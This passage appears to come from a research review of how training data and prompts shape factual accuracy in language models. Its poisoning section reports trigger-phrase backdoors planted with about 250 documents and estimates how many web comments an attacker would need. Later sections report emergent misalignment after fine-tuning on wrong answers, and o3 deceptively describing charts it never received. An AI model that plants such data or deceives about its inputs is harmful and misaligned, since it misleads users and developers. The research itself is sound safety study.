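
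Training would do little to correct this, because a model that ignores the brand but gets the overall proportions right has an average loss of only about 0.008 on the colour word (using natural logarithms). If the two sentences were equally common, the same model's loss would be 0.69, nearly ninety times as much. When one sentence is much rarer, training still pushes the model to learn about Brand B, but only weakly, and many other patterns compete for the same parameters.

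PretrainRL is designed to lower the probability of popular wrong answers so that the right ones become more likely. For each type of question, the researchers collect the wrong answers that the model most often ranks highly. They then train the model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the correct one relative to the popular wrong one, alongside ordinary next-token training on the correct answer. On PopQA, the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 13.1% to 37.7%. Ordinary training on the same facts reached 30.0%, so the pairs contributed about eight points. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 19.4% to 63.4%.

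These gains mostly show how well a model retains rare facts after repeated training on them, because the training data were about 13,000 PopQA questions with their answers, repeated three times. They give little reason to think the model would do better on rare facts outside that training set. If those facts are arbitrary, the reasoning behind the singleton bound implies that it couldn't. The four-billion-parameter model also lost 5.7 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 2.7 on school mathematics problems, though it gained 2.8 on a harder mathematics test.

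One of the paper's examples is meant to show that the model had already stored the correct answer. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked "Yungay Province" 29th, with a probability of about 10⁻³². This is weak evidence of a stored fact, since anyone could guess that answer from the question.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Teaching a model new facts after pretraining can damage what it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues reported this in 2024, and Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the result in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In the 2026 study, they asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters questions about facts, repeating each question many times. They counted a fact as known if every answer was right and unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts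 and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning.

Accuracy on those other facts reached 93% within two passes through the data, as the model picked up the question format. As the model then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%. All the training answers were true, so false data can't have caused the drop.

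There are two main explanations. Kang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers that accompanied unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises their proposal. If those answers were all confident, the model answers confidently too. The other explanation is interference, in which storing a new fact disturbs similar stored facts.

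Kaplan and colleagues separated interference from a habit of guessing by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training with a million realistic names, but by at most 4 points with codes at any scale. Both versions trained the model to answer questions about places it didn't know, so a habit of guessing can't easily explain the difference. Interference can, because the model represents "Bergadena" much as it represents real cities.

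But this experiment counts only errors on facts the model used to know. A habit of guessing should mainly cause errors on facts it never knew, and the evidence on those errors supports Kang and colleagues. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split answers from an instruction dataset into separate claims and questioned a four-billion-parameter model repeatedly to find out which claims it could recall. They then fine-tuned the model on versions of the answers with different shares of known claims, and asked it for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages.

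| Known claims among the factual claims in training | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three training sets contained the same 302 examples of refusing to answer. Only the model trained purely on known claims refused often, presumably because its training answers never required it to state something it didn't know. It made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with about 6,500 for the 50% version, but it also made nearly 1,600 fewer supported ones. A training set with half its claims known did no better than one with none. The answers in the three sets differed somewhat in length, which Becker and colleagues acknowledge they didn't control.

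The forgetting, at least, looks avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. The model then learned almost as many new facts and lost about 2 points instead of 15. A developer who only wants to teach a format can update just the attention layers (the parts of the network that move information between tokens). A model trained this way learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* proposes mixing a few known facts into the last part of training, which takes fewer resources.

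### How web pages become training text

Most pretraining text starts as web pages, and developers discard a large part of it. Software first extracts the readable text from each page and drops the menus, adverts and code. *AICC* (2025), which tests methods of extraction, then follows a fairly standard order:

1. Remove exact copies, by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each document.
2. Identify the language and keep the ones wanted.
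3. Apply simple quality rules, for example about length and repeated lines.
4. Block unsafe pages using lists of web addresses and keywords.
5. Remove near-copies, by estimating how many short word sequences two documents share.

Many developers add a quality classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers train a small model to tell a trusted collection from ordinary web text, score every page by its resemblance to the trusted collection, and keep the top fraction. They then mix the result with other sources, and may have a language model rewrite some of it.

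These cleaning steps change how often facts appear, but none of them checks whether a page is true. Removing copies can reduce a fact that appeared five times to one appearance, so Miao and Kearns argue against removing duplicates everywhere. Their experiments don't settle whether that is right, because they repeated facts known to be true, while people on the web also copy mistakes. Miao and Kearns also concede that heavy repetition could harm a model's ability to learn general rules.

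Filters are most likely to remove rare facts entirely. Suppose a filter keeps 13% of pages, regardless of the facts on them. A fact stated on 50 pages has a 99.9% chance of remaining on at least one, compared with 13% for a fact stated on a single page. Real filters may be worse than this for obscure subjects, since a parish register or a list of match results doesn't look much like an encyclopedia article, even if every line is correct.

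The 13% is realistic. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared unfiltered web text with several filtered versions, and four of the filters kept 13%, 28.2%, 45.3% and 50.4% of the data. It measured how well the trained models predicted text and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to unfiltered data. At every amount of computing power, at least two other datasets beat the one filtered for repetition. *TBDFiltering* (2026) was more favourable to filtering. Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on the same number of tokens chosen at random. The two results are compatible, because a filter can improve test scores without improving the prediction of text in general.

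### Factual accuracy or benchmark scores

The best controlled comparison is *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* by Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026). They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, changing only the text, and scored it on 12 benchmarks. DCLM, Ultra-FineWeb and FineWeb are public collections of web text cleaned in different ways. The two FineWeb rows are for models trained on pages that a classifier rated high or low for educational value. In the last row, half the tokens come from highly rated FineWeb pages and half from such pages that a small model, Gemma 3 1B, rewrote as tables.

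| Training text | Average score | ARC (school science) | TriviaQA (factual questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 13.77 | 15.26 | 13.76 | 9.25 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 13.00 | 15.04 | 14.62 | 9.03 |
| FineWeb, high rating | 11.82 | 17.31 | 11.62 | 7.51 |
| FineWeb, low rating | 8.83 | 3.87 | 10.83 | 8.95 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.83 | 22.76 | 15.45 | 7.38 |

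Choosing educational pages raised the FineWeb average by three points, but the gain was very uneven. The score on school science questions more than quadrupled, the score on TriviaQA rose by 0.8, and the score on everyday situations fell. This is roughly what one would expect from a filter that selects pages resembling school material. Developers judge filters by benchmarks, which is partly circular because a filter can do well by selecting text that resembles the benchmarks. On TriviaQA, the closest of these tests to factual recall, Ultra-FineWeb scores higher than DCLM, although DCLM has the higher average.

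Rewriting showed a similar pattern. Turning pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions raised the average to 15.31. Scores on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, rose 11 points over DCLM, but TriviaQA scores rose only 0.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data whose format matches the tests. Still, the improvement was consistent, as the advantage over plain FineWeb text held for models of up to 6.2 billion parameters and across different random seeds. Their best recipe used a different small model, SmolLM2, to rewrite pages as tables and reached an average of 17.18. They released 486 billion tokens of this rewritten text. Replacing half of the highly rated text with rewritten low-rated pages also raised the average, from 11.82 to 12.99.

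Other measures of quality can also fail to predict usefulness. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), four language models and six human experts ranked four versions of a document collection in the same order, but the versions they preferred didn't make retrieval more accurate. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that stricter filtering of fine-tuning examples raised the average score over six tests slightly, from 67.98 with 1.83 million examples to 68.83 with 1.15 million, but lowered the mathematics score by 2.2 points.

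Benchmark averages can miss factual accuracy, as the rewritten mathematics problems show most clearly. Niklaus and colleagues checked the equations in 10,000 problems from each of six rewriting models. SmolLM2 had the lowest share of correct equations, at 57.3%, and Qwen 3 the highest, at 78.9%. Yet across all four rewriting formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55 on the benchmarks, against 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text, since 7,619 of Qwen 3's problems opened in exactly the same way. Models trained on SmolLM2's text scored slightly higher even on the school mathematics benchmark (11.71 against 11.47), although with scores this low, neither group could do much mathematics.

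## Experiments that train models on false or machine-written text

Text from the web often contradicts itself, and a model trained on it learns from both sides. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours the correct side when both are equally common. The training text was 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem.

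When the errors in the training text were random, the correct solution got 59% of the total probability that an 86-million-parameter model gave to it and all the possible wrong solutions. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give it 50%. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and closer to 50% when the comparison included only solutions of equal length. One likely reason is that a model can't predict a random error from the problem, but can learn a false rule the same way it learns a true one. However, two experiments designed to confirm a version of this idea did not confirm it, and in one of them the correct solution did slightly better than a consistent false rule (55.6%).

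Researchers more often compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, and on that test the same model preferred the correct solution 87% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the model's tendency towards truth. Suppose half of the training text gives the right date for a battle and the other half is split evenly among five wrong dates. A model that copies those frequencies will prefer the right date to any particular wrong one by five to one, even if it has no tendency towards truth. Scattered mistakes on the web are therefore less dangerous than a mistake that many pages share, such as the story that George Fuechsel coined "garbage in, garbage out".

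### A false capital in a guessing game

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, traced how false facts in training text carry over into a model's decisions. They continued training eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on two matched sets of text. The statements matched in number, order and wording, but where one set had "The capital of France is Paris", the other had "The capital of France is Berlin".

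The matched true set matters because any further training can damage a model. One model's score on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, fell by 4.4 points after training on false statements about capitals and by 4.1 points after training on true ones, so the falsehood of the statements accounts for very little of the loss.

In the main experiment, the training text included 1,000 false statements about each altered country. For the two smallest models, false statements made up about 35% of the training text, although 465 true statements about each altered country's capital remained. Few false claims on the web are this dominant, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens once a model has learned a falsehood than of how easily it learns one.

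The direct test compared the probabilities of the two capitals as the continuation of a simple statement. The false capital scored higher in 95.8–100% of cases, depending on the model. Tian and Rizoiu then had the same models take part in a game:

1. A board shows eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others.
2. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The model never sees the whole board.
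3. Each city has its own pattern of correct answers to the seven questions. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers.

The program's rule never changes, so a different pick can only come from different answers. The training text didn't mention the game.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after true / false training | Game accuracy, after true / false training |
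|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

Across all eight models, false training raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's design partly explains this. Any two cities differ in four of the seven answers, which lets the program correct one mistake, and the false capital usually needs at least three of those four answers to beat the true one. But the effect was also limited before the program combined the answers. After false training, the smallest model favoured the false side 42% of the time on a single question that separated the two capitals, compared with 27–29% for models with true training. So a model that always preferred "Berlin"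 to "Paris" in a plain statement still favoured the group containing Paris more often than not.

The training also increased wrong answers other than the false capital. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the city that best matches all of them may be a third one. A search of the results for "Berlin" would miss most of these errors.

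### Correct answers and wrong decisions

When trained on half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). A direct test would find no error in those 15 cases, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct pick to the false capital. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way in about three games.

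The direct test misses this because it records only which capital has the higher probability. For the facts that passed, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable as the false one after true training (measured per token), but only about 1.16 times as probable after false training. For the facts that failed, the false capital was 1.35 times as probable as the true one. When two answers are this close, a change of wording can easily reverse their order, and the game's questions take a different form from the direct test's. Calderon and colleagues' work on recall pointed to a similar problem. Their models had stored many facts that they failed to produce when asked an ordinary question.

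Correcting the facts can even make decisions worse. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on data in which all the true statements about certain capitals had been replaced with false ones, then trained it on the true statements. It again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But its accuracy in the game fell from above 80% before the correction to 10.8%, slightly worse than picking one of the eight cities at random. A model that had seen only true statements before the same correction scored 88.4%. The model first trained on false statements rarely picked the false capital after the correction. It answered the yes-or-no questions nearly at random, giving "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct.

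This result comes from three runs of one small model. When the original false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, correction left game accuracy at 82.7%, down from 88.8%. In similar experiments with other models and subjects, the models that had never seen a false statement also did badly at the game, so those experiments can't show whether false statements caused the poor performance. Leaving the false statements out of further training didn't help either. After 2,048 more updates on other text, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

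### A false number and a false story

The capitals are artificial, so Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people over the fires, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a Qwen model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The false passages made up only 1.76% of the training text. The researchers then gave each model 12 prompts for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson, and none contained the false claim.

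After training on the false posts, 15 of the models' 36 answers stated that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The three runs with false posts varied a lot, with 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, which a search for "183" would have missed.

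The researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording independently. Passages that had the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" led to the arrest claim in 7 of 12 answers. Passages that gave 183 but correctly described charges never led to that claim, although 5 of 12 answers repeated 183. So the models learned the number and the arrest claim separately. The corrected posts mostly prevented the arrest claim, but half of the answers still gave a wrong number of people charged, about the same share as after the false posts.

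The study also applied a simple decision rule, checking whether the number a model gave was above 50 or above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training continued, replies repeating 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The false posts made the decisions worse, but this is weaker evidence than the arrest claims because the model was a poor source for this number anyway. Models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 decisions wrong, and no model ended up answering 24.

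In a further test, adding the correct distinction between arrests and charges to the prompt removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers. Accurate information in the prompt can therefore override a falsehood learned in training, at least when it addresses that falsehood directly.

### How little false text is enough

The bushfire posts were a small share of a small training set, but a few bad documents can also affect a model pretrained on a very large one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a particular phrase was followed by gibberish. Every model learned to produce gibberish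 after the phrase when 250 documents were added, but none did with 100. The number needed was about the same for all sizes, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This is data poisoning with a trigger phrase that had no established meaning for clean text to reinforce. It doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model say that Berlin is the capital of France, because many true statements in the training data contradict a false claim about such a well-known fact. False claims about obscure facts are probably closer to the trigger case.

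A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber, Oermann and colleagues tested false claims without a trigger. They added machine-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used training set. According to NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital, the risk of medically harmful output rose significantly when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%. Standard benchmarks didn't distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, much as MMLU scores barely changed after training on the false capitals.

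Outsiders can post comments on web pages that developers may later use as training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a model. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. About 72% of the comments they inserted in simulation survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages carrying those comments then passed the filters of one public pipeline. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of targeted pages would carry a comment into the training data. An attacker would therefore need to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate ignores defences against automated posting that don't show up in a saved page, so the number of pages needed may be higher.

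Graf and colleagues also pretrained models on text that favoured one company over another, for example Citroën over Renault. When this text was 0.1% of the total, the models preferred the favoured company about 19–21 percentage points more often. At 0.001%, the shift was 3 points for a model with 65 million parameters and 11 points for one with 1.3 billion. The larger model had 20 times as much training text, so it was trained on about 520,000 slanted tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smaller one. The difference in shift therefore does not by itself show that larger models are more vulnerable, and it is compatible with the finding that the absolute amount of such text matters more than its share.

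Post-training on clean examples removed most of the preference in larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the shift fell from 19 points to 2.6 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest. This is encouraging, since developers put chatbots through post-training. But the measurement again compared probabilities directly, and the capital game shows that a model can look normal on such a comparison and still get things wrong when it uses the same information in other ways.

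In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general quality instead of particular claims. They corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured the increase in perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, and a perplexity of 34 is comparable to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training.

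The exponent *a* determines how much harm small doses do. Near its best settings a model's loss is almost flat, so if poison moves the settings by an amount proportional to ε, the loss should rise with ε². Cutting the poison to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a ten-thousandth. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which this reasoning can't explain. Halder and colleagues propose that rare examples are responsible. A learner can resist poison by limiting the influence of extreme examples, but it then loses information from genuine rare examples too. In their simplified model this trade-off can give an exponent of ½, so that a hundredth of the poison still does a tenth of the damage. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

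### Effects beyond the subject of the data

False data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the data don't cover. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples in one narrow area could make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". (A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers don't want, for example deceptively.) In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found the same effect with data that were wrong but harmless.

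Researchers collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted them into five levels, from small slips to nonsense. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each level and then asked it open questions on other subjects. After fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers, the model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time at the mildest level and over 60% at the most extreme. Its general test scores hardly changed.

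Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the cause is a conflict inside the model. After fine-tuning, it wrote wrong answers to new questions in the same subject, but when it had to choose between options, it still gave the true answer the higher probability. The more strongly the original model had favoured the true answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. This experiment can't show whether the conflict is the cause, because the answers the original model rated least plausible were also the most absurd, and training on nonsense might do harm for other reasons.

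In a second experiment, researchers trained the model on a false outcome for each of 12 recent events, using two versions of the training text. For one version, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other version described a world in which the outcome had really happened, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Across the events, misalignment was also greater when a measurement of the model's internal activity still ranked the true outcome well above the false one. The effect is clear, but its explanation remains open because the two versions also differ in wording.

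Developers can't rely on ordinary content filters to catch such data. Two filters flagged at most 2.2% of the false examples, but 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also worry about ordinary updates, because true but surprising news contradicts what a model has learned, just as false news does. Training on the true outcomes of the 12 events didn't raise misalignment, but the model had already strongly favoured those outcomes, so this doesn't show what surprising true news would do.

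### Training on a model's own output

Machine-written text can cause problems even when every sentence is true, because a model's output may be less varied than its training text. Suppose a training set has 100 documents. Fifty state the same common fact, and each of the other fifty states a different rare fact. A model learns from this set and writes 100 new documents, the next model learns only from those, and so on. Each model copies the frequencies in its training set perfectly.

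Each new document has a 1% chance of stating any particular rare fact, so the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A fact that disappears can't return, because the next model isn't trained on it. A fact that happens to appear two or three times is more likely to survive the next round, but it leaves room for fewer other facts.

| Generation | Rare facts left, on average |
|---|---|
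| Original documents | 50 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 |

The common fact has practically no chance of vanishing in one generation. The total number of documents about rare facts doesn't fall on average either, but those documents cover fewer and fewer facts. If the process continues indefinitely, one fact will eventually fill all 100 documents. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that an item with an initial share *q* eventually disappears with probability 1 − *q*, which is 99% for each rare fact here. They describe two stages of "model collapse", an early loss of rare items and a later loss of nearly all variety.

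Real models make the problem worse, because they don't copy frequencies perfectly and later models learn their errors. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, and fine-tuned the next model on the result. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, and later models were 20 to 28 points worse. The later models also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated. The ninth generation, for example, responded to a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits of different colours.

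When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. These models also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. In the example with 100 documents, keeping ten random originals each time would give every lost fact a 10% chance of returning in each generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that discarding old data is unrealistic, because new text on the web is added to what is already there. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models didn't collapse. The example shows why, since no fact can disappear from the training set if the 100 original documents stay, and each new batch is a smaller part of the growing total. For a fact that starts at 1%, the standard deviation of its share then stays below about 0.8 percentage points,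 however many generations follow. If each batch replaces the last, the standard deviation eventually approaches 10 points.

Keeping all the data addresses the strongest version of the worry, but it also keeps the errors. A false statement that one model generates stays in the training set for the next, and deliberate falsehoods can survive machine rewriting. Graf and colleagues passed poisoned text through a rewriting step like those some developers now use. The step removed the gibberish-style attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims.

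The newest evidence comes mostly from controlled mixtures of real and machine-written text. In Niklaus and colleagues' 2026 experiments, replacing half the training text with rewritten pages improved average scores, which is hard to reconcile with the view that machine-written text is harmful in itself. But the experiments covered only a single round of rewriting real pages, not a chain of models trained on one another's output. People also use "model collapse" loosely. When ChatGPT began mentioning goblins unusually often around April 2026, some commentators called it a symptom of collapse, though post-training can make a model's output repetitive without any machine-written text in the training data.

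Early collapse could be hard to notice. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot found in 2024 that a model's overall performance can appear to improve while it gets worse on data about minorities. A developer who tracks only average scores could similarly miss the loss of rare facts.

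## Experiments with missing, misleading or noisy prompts

In the bushfire experiment, a correct statement in the prompt overrode a falsehood that the models had learned in training. A false statement in the prompt can also override a correct fact learned in training. Prompts are much easier to experiment on than training data, because researchers can give the same model two versions of a question, without retraining it, and compare the answers.

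### How a prompt makes a false answer more likely

Every part of the prompt affects the probability of every possible continuation. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, describe hallucination as the case in which a prompt *x* makes a false answer more probable than the true one:

P(false answer | *x*) / P(true answer | *x*) > 1

Suppose a plain question makes the true answer nine times as probable as some false one, and a misleading remark quadruples the false answer's probability relative to the true one. The true answer is still more probable, by nine to four. If the model had favoured the true answer by only three to one, the same remark would make the false answer more probable, by four to three. These figures are invented, and in a real model the effect of a remark varies with the question. But they suggest that misleading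 prompts should do most damage where the model only weakly favours the true answer.

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports roughly this pattern in three models that process both images and text. The researchers kept only the pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly, then overstated the number in the prompt, for example by asking for a description of the four waterlilies in a picture of three. When a picture had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they followed the prompt in about 20–40% of cases, mostly when it overstated the number by one. Above four objects, they followed the prompt in nearly 80–90% of cases, with one answer describing fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

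The models had counted every picture correctly, so inability to count can't explain these errors. But when there were more objects, the models gave the correct count a lower probability and the neighbouring numbers a higher one. Confidence in the count was moderately correlated with resistance to the false number in two models (0.37 and 0.46) and barely correlated in the third (0.1).

The researchers then disabled three to ten attention heads (individual units of the attention layers) in each model. The share of answers that copied the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the share that gave the true number rose from 31–46% to 71–78%. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered copying by only a few percentage points. This is good causal evidence that the false number reached the answer through a few identifiable parts of the network. All three models had about seven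 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large commercial systems.

### Missing information

A prompt can refer to something that isn't there, such as a file the user forgot to attach. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, which covers the model's safety tests, OpenAI describes removing all the charts from CharXiv, a test made up of questions about charts. The right response is to point out that the chart is missing. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by describing a chart the model never received. OpenAI's older o3 model gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. In a similar test with broken web-browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%.

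The training behind this improvement closely resembled the tests. OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. Progress was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. A missing chart is probably also easier to detect than a missing detail in an otherwise ordinary question.

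Retrieval can fail less obviously by supplying documents that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a set of documents sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. For the question about the 2023 Nobel Prize, an article naming Haruki Murakami as the bookmakers' favourite would be relevant but insufficient.

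Joren and colleagues found that Gemma, Google's open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient documents. Adding documents made it much less likely to abstain. Larger commercial models of the time did well with sufficient documents but too often gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

Making the system abstain whenever the documents are insufficient would also block many correct answers, because a model can sometimes supply the missing information from its training. Joren and colleagues instead decided when the model should abstain by combining a judgement of whether the documents were sufficient with the model's own confidence. This required no retraining and raised the share of the model's answers that were correct by 2–10%.

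### Invented details in medical cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease, in each of 300 clinical cases. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. On average, the models did so in 66% of cases.

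A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o did best, dropping from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable token, made no significant difference. This would be expected if the invented detail had already made a false continuation the most probable.

Many of these prompts, like the question about the Storyhouse bookshop, were both flawed and unfamiliar. The training data contains no true statements about a made-up disease that could counteract a false prompt, so the results probably overstate how easily a false premise about a well-known subject would mislead the same models.

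*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the study as unrepresentative of real-world use because the researchers planted false details on purpose. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, Omar replies in effect that false details mislead chatbots whether they are intentional or accidental. Both points seem right. A model receives the same text whether someone mistyped the name of a medical test or invented it, so intention can't affect the answer. But intention does affect how often such prompts occur, which the study can't measure because every case in it contains a fabrication.

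Later work from the same hospital system used more realistic material. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. They also tested the models with health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios. *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts for what appears to be the same study. The models could repeat a false claim when it was written in the usual language of a hospital note. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

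### Irrelevant or excessive text

True but irrelevant statements in a prompt can also cause errors. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked models how many kiwis a boy picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Remarks of this kind lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 65%.

Irrelevant text can also mislead models that write out their reasoning. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find sentences that cause errors when added to a mathematics problem. One of them, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers selected these sentences for their effect, so an average stray remark should do less harm. The doubling could also be a small increase in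 absolute terms if few answers were wrong before.

To find out whether length itself matters, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) made prompts longer while keeping all the necessary information in them, and tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, they report that performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even though the prompts were well within the length that the models officially supported. It fell even when the extra material was mostly blank space, so distraction by irrelevant content can't be the whole explanation. A developer who adds ten more retrieved documents as a precaution may therefore make the model's answers worse.

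The clinical cases complicate this a little. Omar and colleagues found slightly more hallucination with short cases than with longer versions containing the same medical content. Perhaps the invented detail had more influence when there was less text around it. Their long cases were also much shorter than the prompts Du and colleagues used.

### Wording, format and language

Older models could be extremely sensitive to a prompt's layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a label and its content. The accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

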